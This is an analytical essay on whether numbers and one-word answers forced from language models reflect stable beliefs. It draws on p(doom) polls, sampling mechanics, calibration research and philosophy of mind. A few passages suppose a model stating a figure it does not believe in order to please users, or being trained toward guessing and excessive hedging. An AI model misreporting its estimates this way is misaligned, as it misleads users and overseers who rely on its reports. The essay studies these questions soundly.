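# Do the Answers Elicited from Language Models Reveal Stable Beliefs?

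## What happens when a model is made to answer with one number or one word

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them for facts and for judgements, such as whether a bill will pass, whether a company will fail or how likely a catastrophe is. Elicitation means getting a model to state an answer. It covers the wording of the question, the form of reply allowed, and whether the model may reason before replying. A forced answer is a reply restricted to one number, one word or one listed option, with no hedging or explanation.

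Chatbots tend to surround an estimate with caveats, which a user can try to get past by asking for only a number. Whether that number reveals what the model thinks depends on how the model produces it and on whether the model has a stable belief about the question at all.

### Polling chatbots about catastrophe

People often make language models give a single number for "p(doom)", slang for the probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. People shared their own estimates before they asked models for them. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who added that people who produce these numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

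In 2024 a LessWrong forum user asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to estimate the existential risk from AI, and published the reply as *Claude estimates 30-50% likelihood x-risk*. The reply based its range on the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, and others in the field. Another user tried the same prompt on Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, and got 30–40%. A second run gave the same range but largely new arguments, including an arms race between developers and the chance that disaster would come with little warning.

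That user then asked Claude to calculate a specific number within the range. Claude multiplied an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence, a 60% chance of harm if precautions fall short, and a 70% chance that they do fall short, which gives 33.6%. When the user asked whether it really expected those inputs, Claude called them "somewhat vibes-based", raised the 80% to 95%, and lowered the 70% to 60%. These changes nearly cancelled out, and the new result was 34.2%.

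By 2026 anyone could poll dozens of models at once on the AI Roundtable, a public website from the software company Opper. Wunderlich explains in *About the AI Roundtable* that each model answers independently in a single round, with no system prompt, and another model writes the summary. Opper's *AI Roundtable stats* list about 15,900 questions in English and 13,800 in Japanese.

Two of these polls, each with 50 models, asked for the chance of "catastrophic/existential/suffering risks" from AI at or above human level. One Opper poll asked for a reasoned point estimate with a confidence interval. The other asked each model to build its own mathematical model from first principles, without borrowing anyone's estimate, and report the result. The headline figures look compatible, at 10% to 20% for the reasoned estimate and a median of 21% for the mathematical models, but individual models' answers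 were much less consistent between the two polls.

| Model | Reasoned estimate | Own mathematical model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10–20% | 64% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 12% | 24% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 12% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 35% | 17% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 35% | 7% |

MiMo's 35% was for existential catastrophe alone, while its 17% also covered other catastrophes, so the 17% should have been the larger number. When a five-model Opper poll offered fixed ranges, Claude Opus 4.6 picked 26–50%, which contains neither of its answers in the table.

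Some of this could be luck, since each model answered each poll once. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives an idea of how much. It asked 241 models a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, five times at each of the model's reasoning settings. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. A single model answer had a reliability of 0.54, which means that a little under half of the variation among single answers came from differences between repeated runs of the same model at the same setting, and the rest from differences between models and settings. Averaging five runs raised the reliability to 0.85.

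By Kauk's figures, the noise between reruns is roughly four percentage points, far too little to explain Claude Opus 4.6's change from 15% to 63%. But Kauk asked a plain survey question. Answers may well vary more when a prompt has the model invent half a dozen inputs and multiply them. With only one reply per model, Opper's polls cannot separate the effect of the prompt from random variation.

### From the prompt to the number

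Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. The text so far includes the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation and any hidden instructions from the chatbot's operator.

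When a model is prompted with "Probability of X, number only", its whole reply may be just one or two sampled tokens. Suppose the model puts 50% on "30", 30% on "25" and 20% on "20". The user sees only one of these answers. The percentages are token probabilities, so the 50% is the chance that the reply will be "30". It is easy to misread as the model's estimate for X, which in that reply would be 30%.

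A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The model first produces a raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the "30" above keeps its 50%. At $T=0.5$ it rises to about 66%, and at $T=2$ it falls to about 42%. At zero the software always takes the likeliest token.

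Temperature 0 is usually not deterministic in practice, although *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, treats it as such. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 on a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because the number of requests a server processes together varies with traffic and changes the order in which it adds up rounded numbers. The resulting tiny differences occasionally change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. All 1,000 texts agreed for their first 102 tokens, so this should seldom affect a bare two-digit answer, but it is more likely to affect a number at the end of a long chain of reasoning.

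Getting the same number several times is weaker evidence of a settled view than it seems. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with human participants, found that repeated runs at temperature 1 cluster around one likely response and show only a fraction of the variety found among people. Ten identical replies can result from a sharp peak in the model's output distribution under that exact wording, so they don't show that the model considered the question ten times.

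There may also be no number in the model before someone asks for one. Shanahan and colleagues make this point with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to "think of an object" need not pick one. It answers each question consistently with its earlier answers, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. I think the parallel with probabilities is imperfect in only one respect, which is that the trained model and the prompt together fix a measurable distribution over possible replies.

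After training a base model on a vast body of text, developers change that distribution by tuning the model on examples of good replies and rewarding the replies that people rate highly. This later training gives a chatbot its conversational style, including its hedging. Anthropic trains Claude with a document that sets out the character it wants, and *Claude's Constitution* states that the content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Models can also hedge too much. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview with a section on "excessive uncertainty" in the model's replies about its own experiences. An instruction to give only a number removes the hedge from the reply, but the training still affects how likely the model is to answer "30" rather than "20".

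According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models' confidence tracks correctness reasonably well in multiple-choice tests, but later training weakens this link even where the models get more answers right. This is partly because some benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Under that rule, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing.

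If the model may reason first, the number depends on the reasoning. Writing $r$ for a possible piece of written reasoning,

$$P(\text{number} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{number} \mid \text{prompt}, r)$$

so the software in effect draws a line of argument and then draws a number given that argument. Order matters a great deal here. In the Claude Opus exchange the range stood in the opening sentence and the arguments came after it, so those arguments could not have produced the range. They were continuations of a text that already contained "30-40%", which is probably why they could change while it stayed.

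The same thing may have happened in Opper's poll of home-made models. Opper prints each answer above its working, and several answers do not follow from the working. Kimi K2.5 Fast calculated 58%, then cited a "potential overlap" between two of its factors and cut the result to 27%. Trinity calculated 10.6% and reported 7%. GPT-5.5 pro reported 1%, but the formula and inputs in its reply give about 24%. If the models wrote their answers first, they were partly working towards a number they had already given. Arithmetic slips would also explain some of the mismatches.

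In Kauk's study, the estimates barely differed between no reasoning and maximum reasoning, but the top of the 90% interval rose. Compared with the medium setting, it was 1.5 percentage points lower without reasoning and 2.7 points higher at the maximum.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls a model's 30% "good" or "real" may mean any of four things. The first is that the model's probabilities are accurate, or close to what happens, and calibrated, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. The second is that its answer is stable, staying the same when someone repeats the question, rewords it or applies mild pressure. The third is that its probabilities are coherent, which means they obey the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 100%. The fourth is that the number expresses a credence, a degree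 of belief between 0 and 1, that the model actually has. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a credence.

Each can turn up without the other three, as forecasts of rain show.

Suppose a weather office has two forecasters, and a coin toss decides which one answers the phone. One always gives the local average chance of rain, 30%. The other is a skilled meteorologist. Both are calibrated, so the office is too. But the office as a whole has no opinion about tomorrow, because the answer depends on who picks up. A caller who asks twice about tomorrow may hear 30% and then 80%, and one who asks about rain and then about no rain may hear 30% for rain and 20% for no rain.

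A card with "30%" printed on it is perfectly stable, because the answer is the same for every question. But that means the answer is 30% for both rain and no rain, which is incoherent. The answers are also miscalibrated, since one of the two always happens and so events rated at 30% come true half the time.

A program could pick a random percentage for rain and assign the remainder to no rain. Its two probabilities would always sum to 100%, but they would change on every run and be unrelated to the weather.

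Finally, a person can believe something even if the probabilities he gives for it are inconsistent and his predictions are unreliable. For example, a farmer who calls off the harvest because he is convinced it will rain might tell one neighbour that the chance of rain is 90%, tell another that it is 75%, and tell his wife that the chance of a dry day is 20%. His forecasts might also be wrong about as often as they are right.

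Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be tested for accuracy, because there is no record of past human extinctions to check them against. Agreement between models doesn't establish accuracy either. Kauk thinks the common answer of about 10% plausibly reflects an average of what humans have written, and 18% of the explanations he collected mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. He also writes that "model outputs are not beliefs". That is a position on the fourth property, which his data can't settle because they are about stated numbers.

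### An invented example

The following case and all its numbers are invented. Someone asks a model whether a city's new tram line will open by June, and puts the question in five ways, each in a fresh conversation:

- Allowed only a number, the model answers 30%.
- Allowed to reason first, it answers 22%.
- Asked for the probability that the line will not open by June, it answers 75%.
- Allowed only one word, it answers "unlikely".
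- Offered a bet that costs $1 and pays back $4 if the line opens, it declines.

At 30% the bet is worth taking, because it gains 20 cents on average. At 25%, the figure that the 75% implies, it breaks even, and at 22% it loses 12 cents.

The 30% was a single draw, and the model might give a different number on a second try, under a different wording, or after the user expressed doubt. The form of the question may also change the forecast. The model's "unlikely" agrees with its 30% only if it attaches something near 30% to that word, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a way to check this by giving a model a number, asking for a word, and then asking separately what number the word stands for. The 30% and the 75% sum to 105%, so they are incoherent. The refused bet is evidence about whether stated numbers predict what a model does, and the gap between 30% and 22% raises the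 question of whether the quick answer or the reasoned one is closer to the model's view, if it has one. Researchers could also look inside the model while it writes "30" and search for a quantity that matches.

How much these mismatches count against the 30% depends on what a forced answer is supposed to reveal. The 105% is alarming if we read the answer as a report of a stored credence, but hardly surprising if we read it as a plausible continuation of the prompt.

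## Three views of what a forced answer shows

Someone might ask a chatbot for a bare number, with no caveats, and take the reply as its real opinion. This assumes that the model already had an opinion and that banning caveats revealed it. On the reported-belief view, both assumptions are right. On the constructed-answer view, the model had no settled opinion, and the question led it to produce an answer that looks like one. On the internal-state view, the model may well have an opinion, but its words can differ from it, so researchers should look for it in the activity inside the network.

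### The answer reports a belief

According to the reported-belief view, training adds hedging to an estimate the model already has, and forcing an answer removes the hedging. Similarly, a surgeon asked about the risks of an operation may begin by saying that every case is different. If the patient insists on a number and she replies "about one in twenty", most people would assume that she had something like that in mind all along. The view is most plausible where the hedging carries no information, as when a model attaches the same warnings to a forecast of 5% and a forecast of 60%.

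The surgeon has beliefs to report, and interpretationism is the theory on which a language model most readily has them too. It holds that a system has whatever beliefs best explain and predict its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, associate it with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On their account, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Neither definition mentions the brain. For example, a man who takes an umbrella out on a dry morning wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain. His beliefs and desires have to be worked out together, because if he wanted to get wet, he would have to believe that the umbrella leaks.

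Degrees of belief fit the same scheme. Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist who writes about the psychology of language models, points to a theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage. If an agent's choices are consistent enough (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C, for instance), they fix a probability function $P$ and a utility function $u$ such that the agent prefers act $a$ to act $b$ exactly when

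$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(a(s)) > \sum_s P(s)\,u(b(s))$$

Here each $s$ is a way the world might be, and $a(s)$ is the result of act $a$ if the world is that way. $P$ is then the agent's belief. In the invented tram example, suppose the model is offered a ticket worth 100 dollars if the line opens by June, and every dollar matters equally to it. If it would pay 28 dollars for the ticket but not 32, its credence lies between 28% and 32%, and the 30% it wrote was a true report. If it would not pay even 10 dollars, its credence is below 10%, even though it wrote 30%.

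So interpretationism supports the reported-belief view only if the number a model writes fits the rest of its behaviour, in which case the number counts as the model's credence. Wilder describes a scale from an agent with no beliefs, whose response in one situation doesn't help an observer predict its response in another, to a perfect maximiser of expected utility. In simple decision tasks, he and a student found strong models fairly close to what the theory requires.

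Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a system that only writes text can still have enough behaviour to interpret, because much of what people do now is done in text, and a person who could act in no other way would still have beliefs. They cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The older of two ChatGPT versions made higher offers after playing the responder, while the newer version's offers stayed the same.

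There is a better case for attributing beliefs to coding agents, models that plan and carry out programming work with software tools. They break a goal into parts, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails, and this is hard to describe without mentioning what the agent takes the state of the code to be. But the user sets the goal, and a session typically starts with no memory of the last one. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models' dispositions to act are robust enough for belief and desire.

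Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give a more direct argument, which Millière and Buckner (2026) summarise in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. People say, and mean literally, that ChatGPT answered their question. Answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that the model answered should accept that it has them. Even if this argument works, it doesn't show that the model believes the answer it gave, since a quiz contestant can answer a question by guessing.

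Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. A slight change of wording can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another instance is writing. Claude Opus 4.6's answers of 15% and 63% in Opper's two polls would then be no more contradictory than the answers of two different people. The second is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its words vary because it says what serves that goal instead of what it believes.

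Both replies preserve the idea that the model has beliefs, but they make the number less useful to the person who wanted it. If each conversation has its own believer, the 30% is the belief of one instance and is no guide to "what Claude thinks". (Wilder raises the same problem when he asks whether the believer is the model, the model with a particular system prompt, or the model with a whole conversation.) If the model says what pleases, the 30% is its guess at what the user wants to hear, and removing the caveats does not make that guess sincere.

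### From an answer to a credence

Researchers routinely write that a model is 75% confident of something. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask what such statements mean and whether they are justified.

Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally. Few of the propositions involved are about which token comes next, so "confidence" is not generally shorthand for token probability. Keeling and Street also argue that these researchers want more than usefully calibrated numbers, because they say they want honest models, and some of them worry about a model that is calibrated only because it imitates a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has a real confidence that the imitation could fail to match. Keeling and Street take this confidence, or credence,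 to be a psychologically real state that helps to cause behaviour, as it does in people. An interpretationist who offers Savage's $P$, a summary of the model's choices, is claiming less than that.

Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is more cautious. They think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They set aside models' self-reports, since a system trained to imitate human language would talk about its confidence whether or not it had credences. They find arguments from abilities more promising. If a model can move through a simulated space by text commands and then describe the layout, perhaps it has degrees of confidence about what is where. But it may instead have learned patterns in language that suffice for the task, and nobody has shown that credences are the better explanation.

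The epistemic claim is the most serious challenge to forced answers. It holds that the usual methods may fail to measure a model's credences even if it has them. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Keeling and Street object that the reply is a random draw, so chance determines whether the model reports the right number. On its own, this objection is modest. If nearly all of 100 draws fall between 93% and 97%, a single draw will rarely be far off, and Keeling and Street find it plausible that people's reports of their own confidence are similarly imprecise.

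Another method is to ask a factual question many times and count the answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 replies out of 100, the researcher infers a confidence of about 95%. Users can artificially increase this consistency by lowering the temperature or sampling only from the most likely tokens. Keeling and Street think that neutral settings fix that, but they know of no mechanism that would make the frequency of an answer match the model's confidence in it. There is even reason to expect a mismatch, since someone who is 70% sure that it was Fincher and has to name one person should name Fincher every time.

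The remaining method is to ask a yes-or-no question and read the token probability of "Yes". Keeling and Street try several rules for turning token probabilities into a credence, and some invented figures show where each goes wrong. Suppose that, asked whether Fincher directed the film, a model puts 60% on "Yes", 10% on equivalents such as "Sure", 15% on "No", 12% on "Probably" and 3% on irrelevant tokens. Counting only "Yes" gives 60% and ignores the fact that "Sure" means the same. Adding the equivalents gives 70%, but affirmations and denials together then fall short of 100%. Dividing by their total gives

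$$cr(X) = \frac{0.60 + 0.10}{0.60 + 0.10 + 0.15} \approx 0.82$$

This rule discards "Probably", even though that answer expresses an attitude to the question just as "Yes" does. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "Probably". The probabilities also change when "Did Fincher direct it?" becomes "Is it true that Fincher directed it?", so anyone who bases a rule on one wording has to justify that choice.

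Telling a model to answer only yes or no reduces the problem of answers like "Probably", because it shifts most of the probability onto the two permitted words. But "Probably" may have been the word that best fit the model's attitude.

### The question makes the answer

Survey researchers had this trouble with people long before chatbots. The same person often answers the same question differently at different times, and seemingly trivial changes to a questionnaire can change the results. The conventional explanation was that people have opinions but interviews measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman (1992) abandoned that explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They proposed that most people don't have opinions as specific as the questions, but are torn over most political issues and answer from whatever ideas come to mind at that moment.

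A hypothetical case shows how much this can make a person's answers vary even when her mind doesn't change. Suppose 60% of what a woman knows about a proposed tax supports it. Each time a pollster calls, she thinks of three considerations at random and goes with the majority. The chance that she supports the tax is $0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$. The chance that she gives opposite answers in two interviews is $2 \times 0.648 \times 0.352$, or about 46%. If the pollster mentions the schools the tax would fund, she thinks of different considerations and the odds change. Her 60–40 mixture of considerations is stable, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't reveal it.

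The psychologist Paul Slovic similarly concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the method of asking helps to shape it. In his experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, many people chose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. If they had held a preference beforehand, choosing and pricing should both have revealed it.

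All this applies easily to language models. A model's reply depends on the text in front of it and a random draw, so the prompt affects the reply much as a passing mood or the morning's news affects a person's answer. Shanahan and colleagues, whose game of twenty questions showed that a chatbot need not have picked an object before it names one, also suggest that a chatbot plays a character, usually a helpful assistant, and writes what that character would say next. On this account, "30%" is the character's answer. A prompt that casts the model as an anxious safety researcher may produce a different answer from one that casts it as a sceptical economist, without either being the model's own view.

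Some philosophers deny that a forced answer means anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have a literal meaning. In their example, a woman sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Most people would judge that she said something false, although her words would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment, so her intention must have settled what the word meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions. The models learn to predict tokens, and the sequence "bat" gets the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the text is about.

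The last step is weak because the code is the same only where the text enters the network. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then updates a word's representation using the words around it, which gives the network a way to tell the two bats apart. Mandelkern and Linzen reply differently, arguing that a word can get its reference from the community that uses it. If a student repeats a bad website's claim that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, she says something false about Peano, even if she knows nothing else about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a reference in this way still requires intending to use the name as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

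The constructed-answer view does not need the argument that model outputs are meaningless, which would apply to a long, careful essay as much as to a bare "30%" and so has no special bearing on forced answers. A milder position, defended by Lederman and Mahowald (2024) in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, supports the view better. It holds that even a model's new sentences can inherit their meaning from the human writing behind them. A model could then be like a library, which is full of meaningful statements about the future but has no opinion about any of them. Lederman and Mahowald also raise a difficulty for this comparison. Models seem able to invent names for new things, such as the parts of a picture they have just drawn in text characters, and this seems to take an intention, which a library does not have.

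The best objection to the constructed-answer view is that a person can construct an answer on the spot and still believe it. Hardly anyone has considered whether Julius Caesar owned a wristwatch, but everyone would say no, and would say so again next week if the question were worded differently. It would be odd to say that they didn't believe it until someone asked. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake, the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that because developers first trained a model to predict tokens, it can do nothing else. The training objective describes how the model was produced but doesn't establish what it now does.

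A defender can accept all of this and reply that the view holds more for some questions than for others. The answer about Caesar is the same however the question is asked, because everything people know about him supports it. A forecast of AI catastrophe draws on considerations for and against, so the wording can determine which of them count. Zaller and Feldman also limited their claim to most people and most political issues. On this version of the view, models can have beliefs about many plain facts but have no settled number for the contested questions on which people most want one.

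Yudkowsky has long objected to forcing people to give numbers. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), he compares it to catching a ball by calculating probabilities for where it will land, when the brain already has a better method. His main example is a conference talk about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the world. The speaker gave at least a one-in-1,000 chance that the safety analysis contained an error, and at least a one-in-1,000 chance that disaster would follow if it did, which multiply to one in a million. Yudkowsky writes that a lottery machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him substantially more than the collider. Yet he could not claim to be able to make a million statements as safe as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He does not resolve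 the inconsistency, because adjusting a made-up number to fit would not make it more accurate.

Claude reached its 33.6% for AI catastrophe by the procedure Yudkowsky is attacking. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he also complains about people trading such figures at parties, and suggests that they ask each other what minimum policy would prevent extinction.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* takes the other side. It argues that everyone accepts "humanity probably won't land on Mars before 2050" as a meaningful and useful statement, even if experts base it on intuition rather than a formal model. A number expresses the same kind of judgment more precisely. Yudkowsky himself accepts that putting numbers on hunches can help people notice that their hunches conflict.

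His complaint only partly supports the constructed-answer view, however. He thinks people do have a wordless sense of how likely things are, and that the number they give misrepresents it. If something similar is true of language models, there is a state behind the answer, but the answer is a poor way to find it.

### The belief is inside the model

Representationalism, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, says that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in causing behaviour. According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation have largely converged on two conditions. The state must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information. In the tram line example, some pattern of activity in the network would have to vary with how likely a June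 opening is, given the model's information. If researchers altered that pattern, the model's stated number, its bets and its advice to passengers should all change to match.

The state must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes trigger it too. If the state means "whatever triggers this", the frog never makes a mistake. Most theories therefore add that a state has a function, something it is supposed to detect. Evolution supplies the function in frogs, and training might supply it in models.

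The case for looking inside the network starts with how developers train chatbots. People who rate a chatbot's replies see only the replies, so their ratings cannot directly correct a mismatch between what it writes and what the network represents. The replies are also poor evidence of such a mismatch. A model that believes a claim is 10% likely but writes 30% to please the user produces the same text as a model that writes 30% with no view at all. Researchers with access to a network can also read and change every number in it, which nobody can do with a brain. For this reason, Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question of belief to be easier for representationalists to answer than for interpretationists.

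But instability appears at this level too. If a state steers the answer under one wording but has no effect under another, it is doubtful that the state is a belief. Keeling and Street add that a signal can track the truth of statements without being belief-like. For instance, a kind of desire would track the truth if the model happened to want mostly true things. The signal might also mark statements only as true or false, without degrees, and then it would not be a credence.

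Defenders of the internal-state view reply that a candidate state can meet or fail these requirements, and philosophers such as Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed explicit standards for internal belief. That reply is fair if the search for such a state can fail. But a researcher who finds no suitable state can always say that the belief is somewhere else in the network, and unless the search has a stopping point, no evidence can count against the view.

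### People change their answers too

People fail many of the tests that models fail. They are more willing to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable, as in "all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, therefore some roses fade quickly." Lampinen and colleagues, whose work Millière and Buckner describe, found the same bias in language models. Wilder points out that nobody meets the standards of an ideally rational agent. We still credit people with beliefs, so these failures alone may not show that models lack them.

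This reply succeeds against the claim that inconsistent answers rule out belief altogether, because by that test no human would have beliefs.

The comparison with people gives much less support to the claim that a forced answer reports a belief. Zaller and Feldman denied that most respondents hold the opinions that surveys record, because people's answers to pollsters shift. Some respondents don't even try to report an opinion, and answer to back their party or annoy the pollster. We can credit a voter with beliefs about her job, her street and her children's school, but we may be wrong to count her answer to a pollster about tariffs as a belief too. If models are like people in this respect, a model could have many beliefs and still have no view that corresponds to its answer of 30%.

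Shared errors are also weaker evidence of a shared psychology than they seem. Models learn from text that people wrote, which reflects human biases, so a model could reproduce those biases whether or not it believed anything.

People also give an observer more evidence of what they believe. The farmer who told three listeners three different chances of rain still called off the harvest, and if his wife points out that his numbers differ, he will remember saying them and may correct himself. A model usually starts its next conversation with none of the earlier text, so it has no previous answer to correct or stay consistent with. But both the constructed-answer view and the internal-state view can be tested more directly on models than they were on people. An experimenter can ask a model the same question 1,000 times without its remembering the earlier attempts, and can examine what happens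 inside it. Survey researchers could do neither with people, which is one reason their argument about whether answers reflect existing opinions has been so hard to settle.

The size of the inconsistency matters too. The noise between Kauk's reruns is small enough to be compatible with a credence of about 10%, but no single credence fits both answers Claude Opus 4.6 gave in Opper's polls.

### Six questions that divide the views

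The three views lead to different expectations that researchers can check. The table lists them for contested forecasts, such as the tram line or an AI catastrophe. The views hardly differ on plain facts: under all three, a model should name Paris however someone asks for the capital of France.

| Question | Reported belief | Constructed answer | Internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer survive repetition, rewording and pressure? | Yes, apart from small variations around one value | Only while the prompt brings up the same considerations | The words may change while the internal state stays the same |
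| Does the form of the question change the forecast? | Little, beyond rounding | Often, because the form helps to produce the answer | It may change the words, but should barely affect the state |
| Do the model's probabilities fit together? | Roughly, even across separate conversations | Mainly when the model can see its other answers | The internal quantities should fit together better than the words |
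| Do stated numbers predict what the model does? | Yes | Weakly, because each action is a fresh response to a different prompt | Less well than the internal state does |
| Is an answer without reasoning closer to the model's view? | Perhaps, but a reasoned answer should land nearby | Neither is closer, because there was no prior view | Whichever matches the internal state, which the text cannot settle |
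| What do internal states add? | Confirmation of what the answer already showed | No single quantity that holds across wordings | A quantity that holds across wordings and changes the model's behaviour when researchers alter it |

Unstable or incoherent answers would count against the reported-belief view, but the other two views both allow for them, so only the evidence about actions and internal states can decide between those two. Stable answers support the reported-belief view less than they seem to, because models that had all absorbed the same stock figure from human writing would also repeat it reliably. Kauk suspects that models do this when they put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%.

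## Whether one-word answers survive repetition, rewording and pressure

If a model answers "yes" to a question today and "no" to the same question tomorrow, at most one of those answers can report a settled view. Answers given in words or chosen from a list are convenient for testing stability because researchers don't have to decide how many percentage points count as a real change. The mildest test is to ask the question again. Researchers also reorder the options, reword the question, let the model answer in its own words, show it misleading text and, most severely, tell it that it is wrong.

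### Asking again

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff then checked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. They counted a chatbot as consistent if it gave materially the same answer over time and under different wordings. Many of the answers were reliable, and the chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one where a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer.

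Over ten weeks, though, an answer can change for reasons other than an unstable belief. The developer may have updated the chatbot, or a web search may have returned a different page. A steady answer can also be wrong, and Full Fact found chatbots that didn't update their answers when a policy or figure had changed.

Researchers can avoid these complications by keeping the model fixed and repeating the question within minutes, but they need many repeats to learn much. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time will still give it ten times in a row in about 35% of attempts. Researchers need 29 identical replies to be 95% confident that the model gives other answers less than a tenth of the time, and that result applies only to the exact wording they used.

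Asking again inside one conversation is a different test, because the model can see what it said before. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answer a multiple-choice question over and over in a single text, one letter per line. Before each new letter they computed the probability the model gave to every option. Call that set of probabilities $\theta_n$ after the answers $A_1, \dots, A_n$. A coherent reasoner should satisfy

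$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+k} \mid A_1, \dots, A_n] = \theta_n$$

for any number $k$ of further answers. In other words, it should never expect its view to move in a predictable direction. Someone who is 60% confident of option B, and knows that she will be 75% confident after saying so a few times, should be 75% confident already, since hearing herself repeat it tells her nothing about B.

Llama failed this test at first. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. When Kim and colleagues started the text with five answers from separate, ordinary runs, most of the drift disappeared. They suggest that the earlier answers give the model a summary of its own uncertainty, with five identical letters indicating confidence and a mixture indicating doubt. If so, repeated asking partly creates the stability it seems to reveal. Getting the same reply five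 times in one chat may therefore show little more than the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers.

### One opinion from 12 models

Agreement between different models looks like stronger evidence than agreement between repeated runs of one model. ModelCompare, a model-comparison website, asked 12 current models from ten developers in three countries for their most controversial opinion of humans (*Every AI model has the same “controversial” take on humans*, 2026). It asked each model three times and told it not to hedge. One model refused once, and the website judged that 29 of the 35 answers expressed the same opinion, that people believe what their group believes and invent the reasons afterwards. GPT-6.1 Sol's version was "Humans are more loyal to belonging than to truth." Seven models gave the shared opinion every time, and all 12 gave it at least once.

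The category is loose, since nine of its 29 answers don't mention a group. GPT-6 Astra's "talent for making convenience look like principle" is about self-interest, and a person could accept it while denying that people are conformists. The 29 answers do share the theme that people deceive themselves about their motives, but that is a much broader claim.

The seven unanimous models do not appear to have firmer convictions than the other five. If every model had the same 83% chance of giving the shared opinion on each try (29 out of 35), about 57% of them, or 6.8 out of 12, would be expected to give it three times in a row. The other five gave a different opinion at least once or, in Grok's case, declined to answer once. Claude Opus 5.5 first replied that humans "are far more decent than they believe they are", and on the next run said that most reasons people give for their choices are stories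 they made up later.

The obvious explanation for the overlap is that the 12 models learned from much of the same writing, and the idea that people rationalise their group loyalties is common in popular psychology. It is also a safe answer when someone demands controversy, because it criticises everyone without singling anyone out. The models' agreement is therefore weak evidence that the idea is true, and even weaker evidence that each model evaluated it independently.

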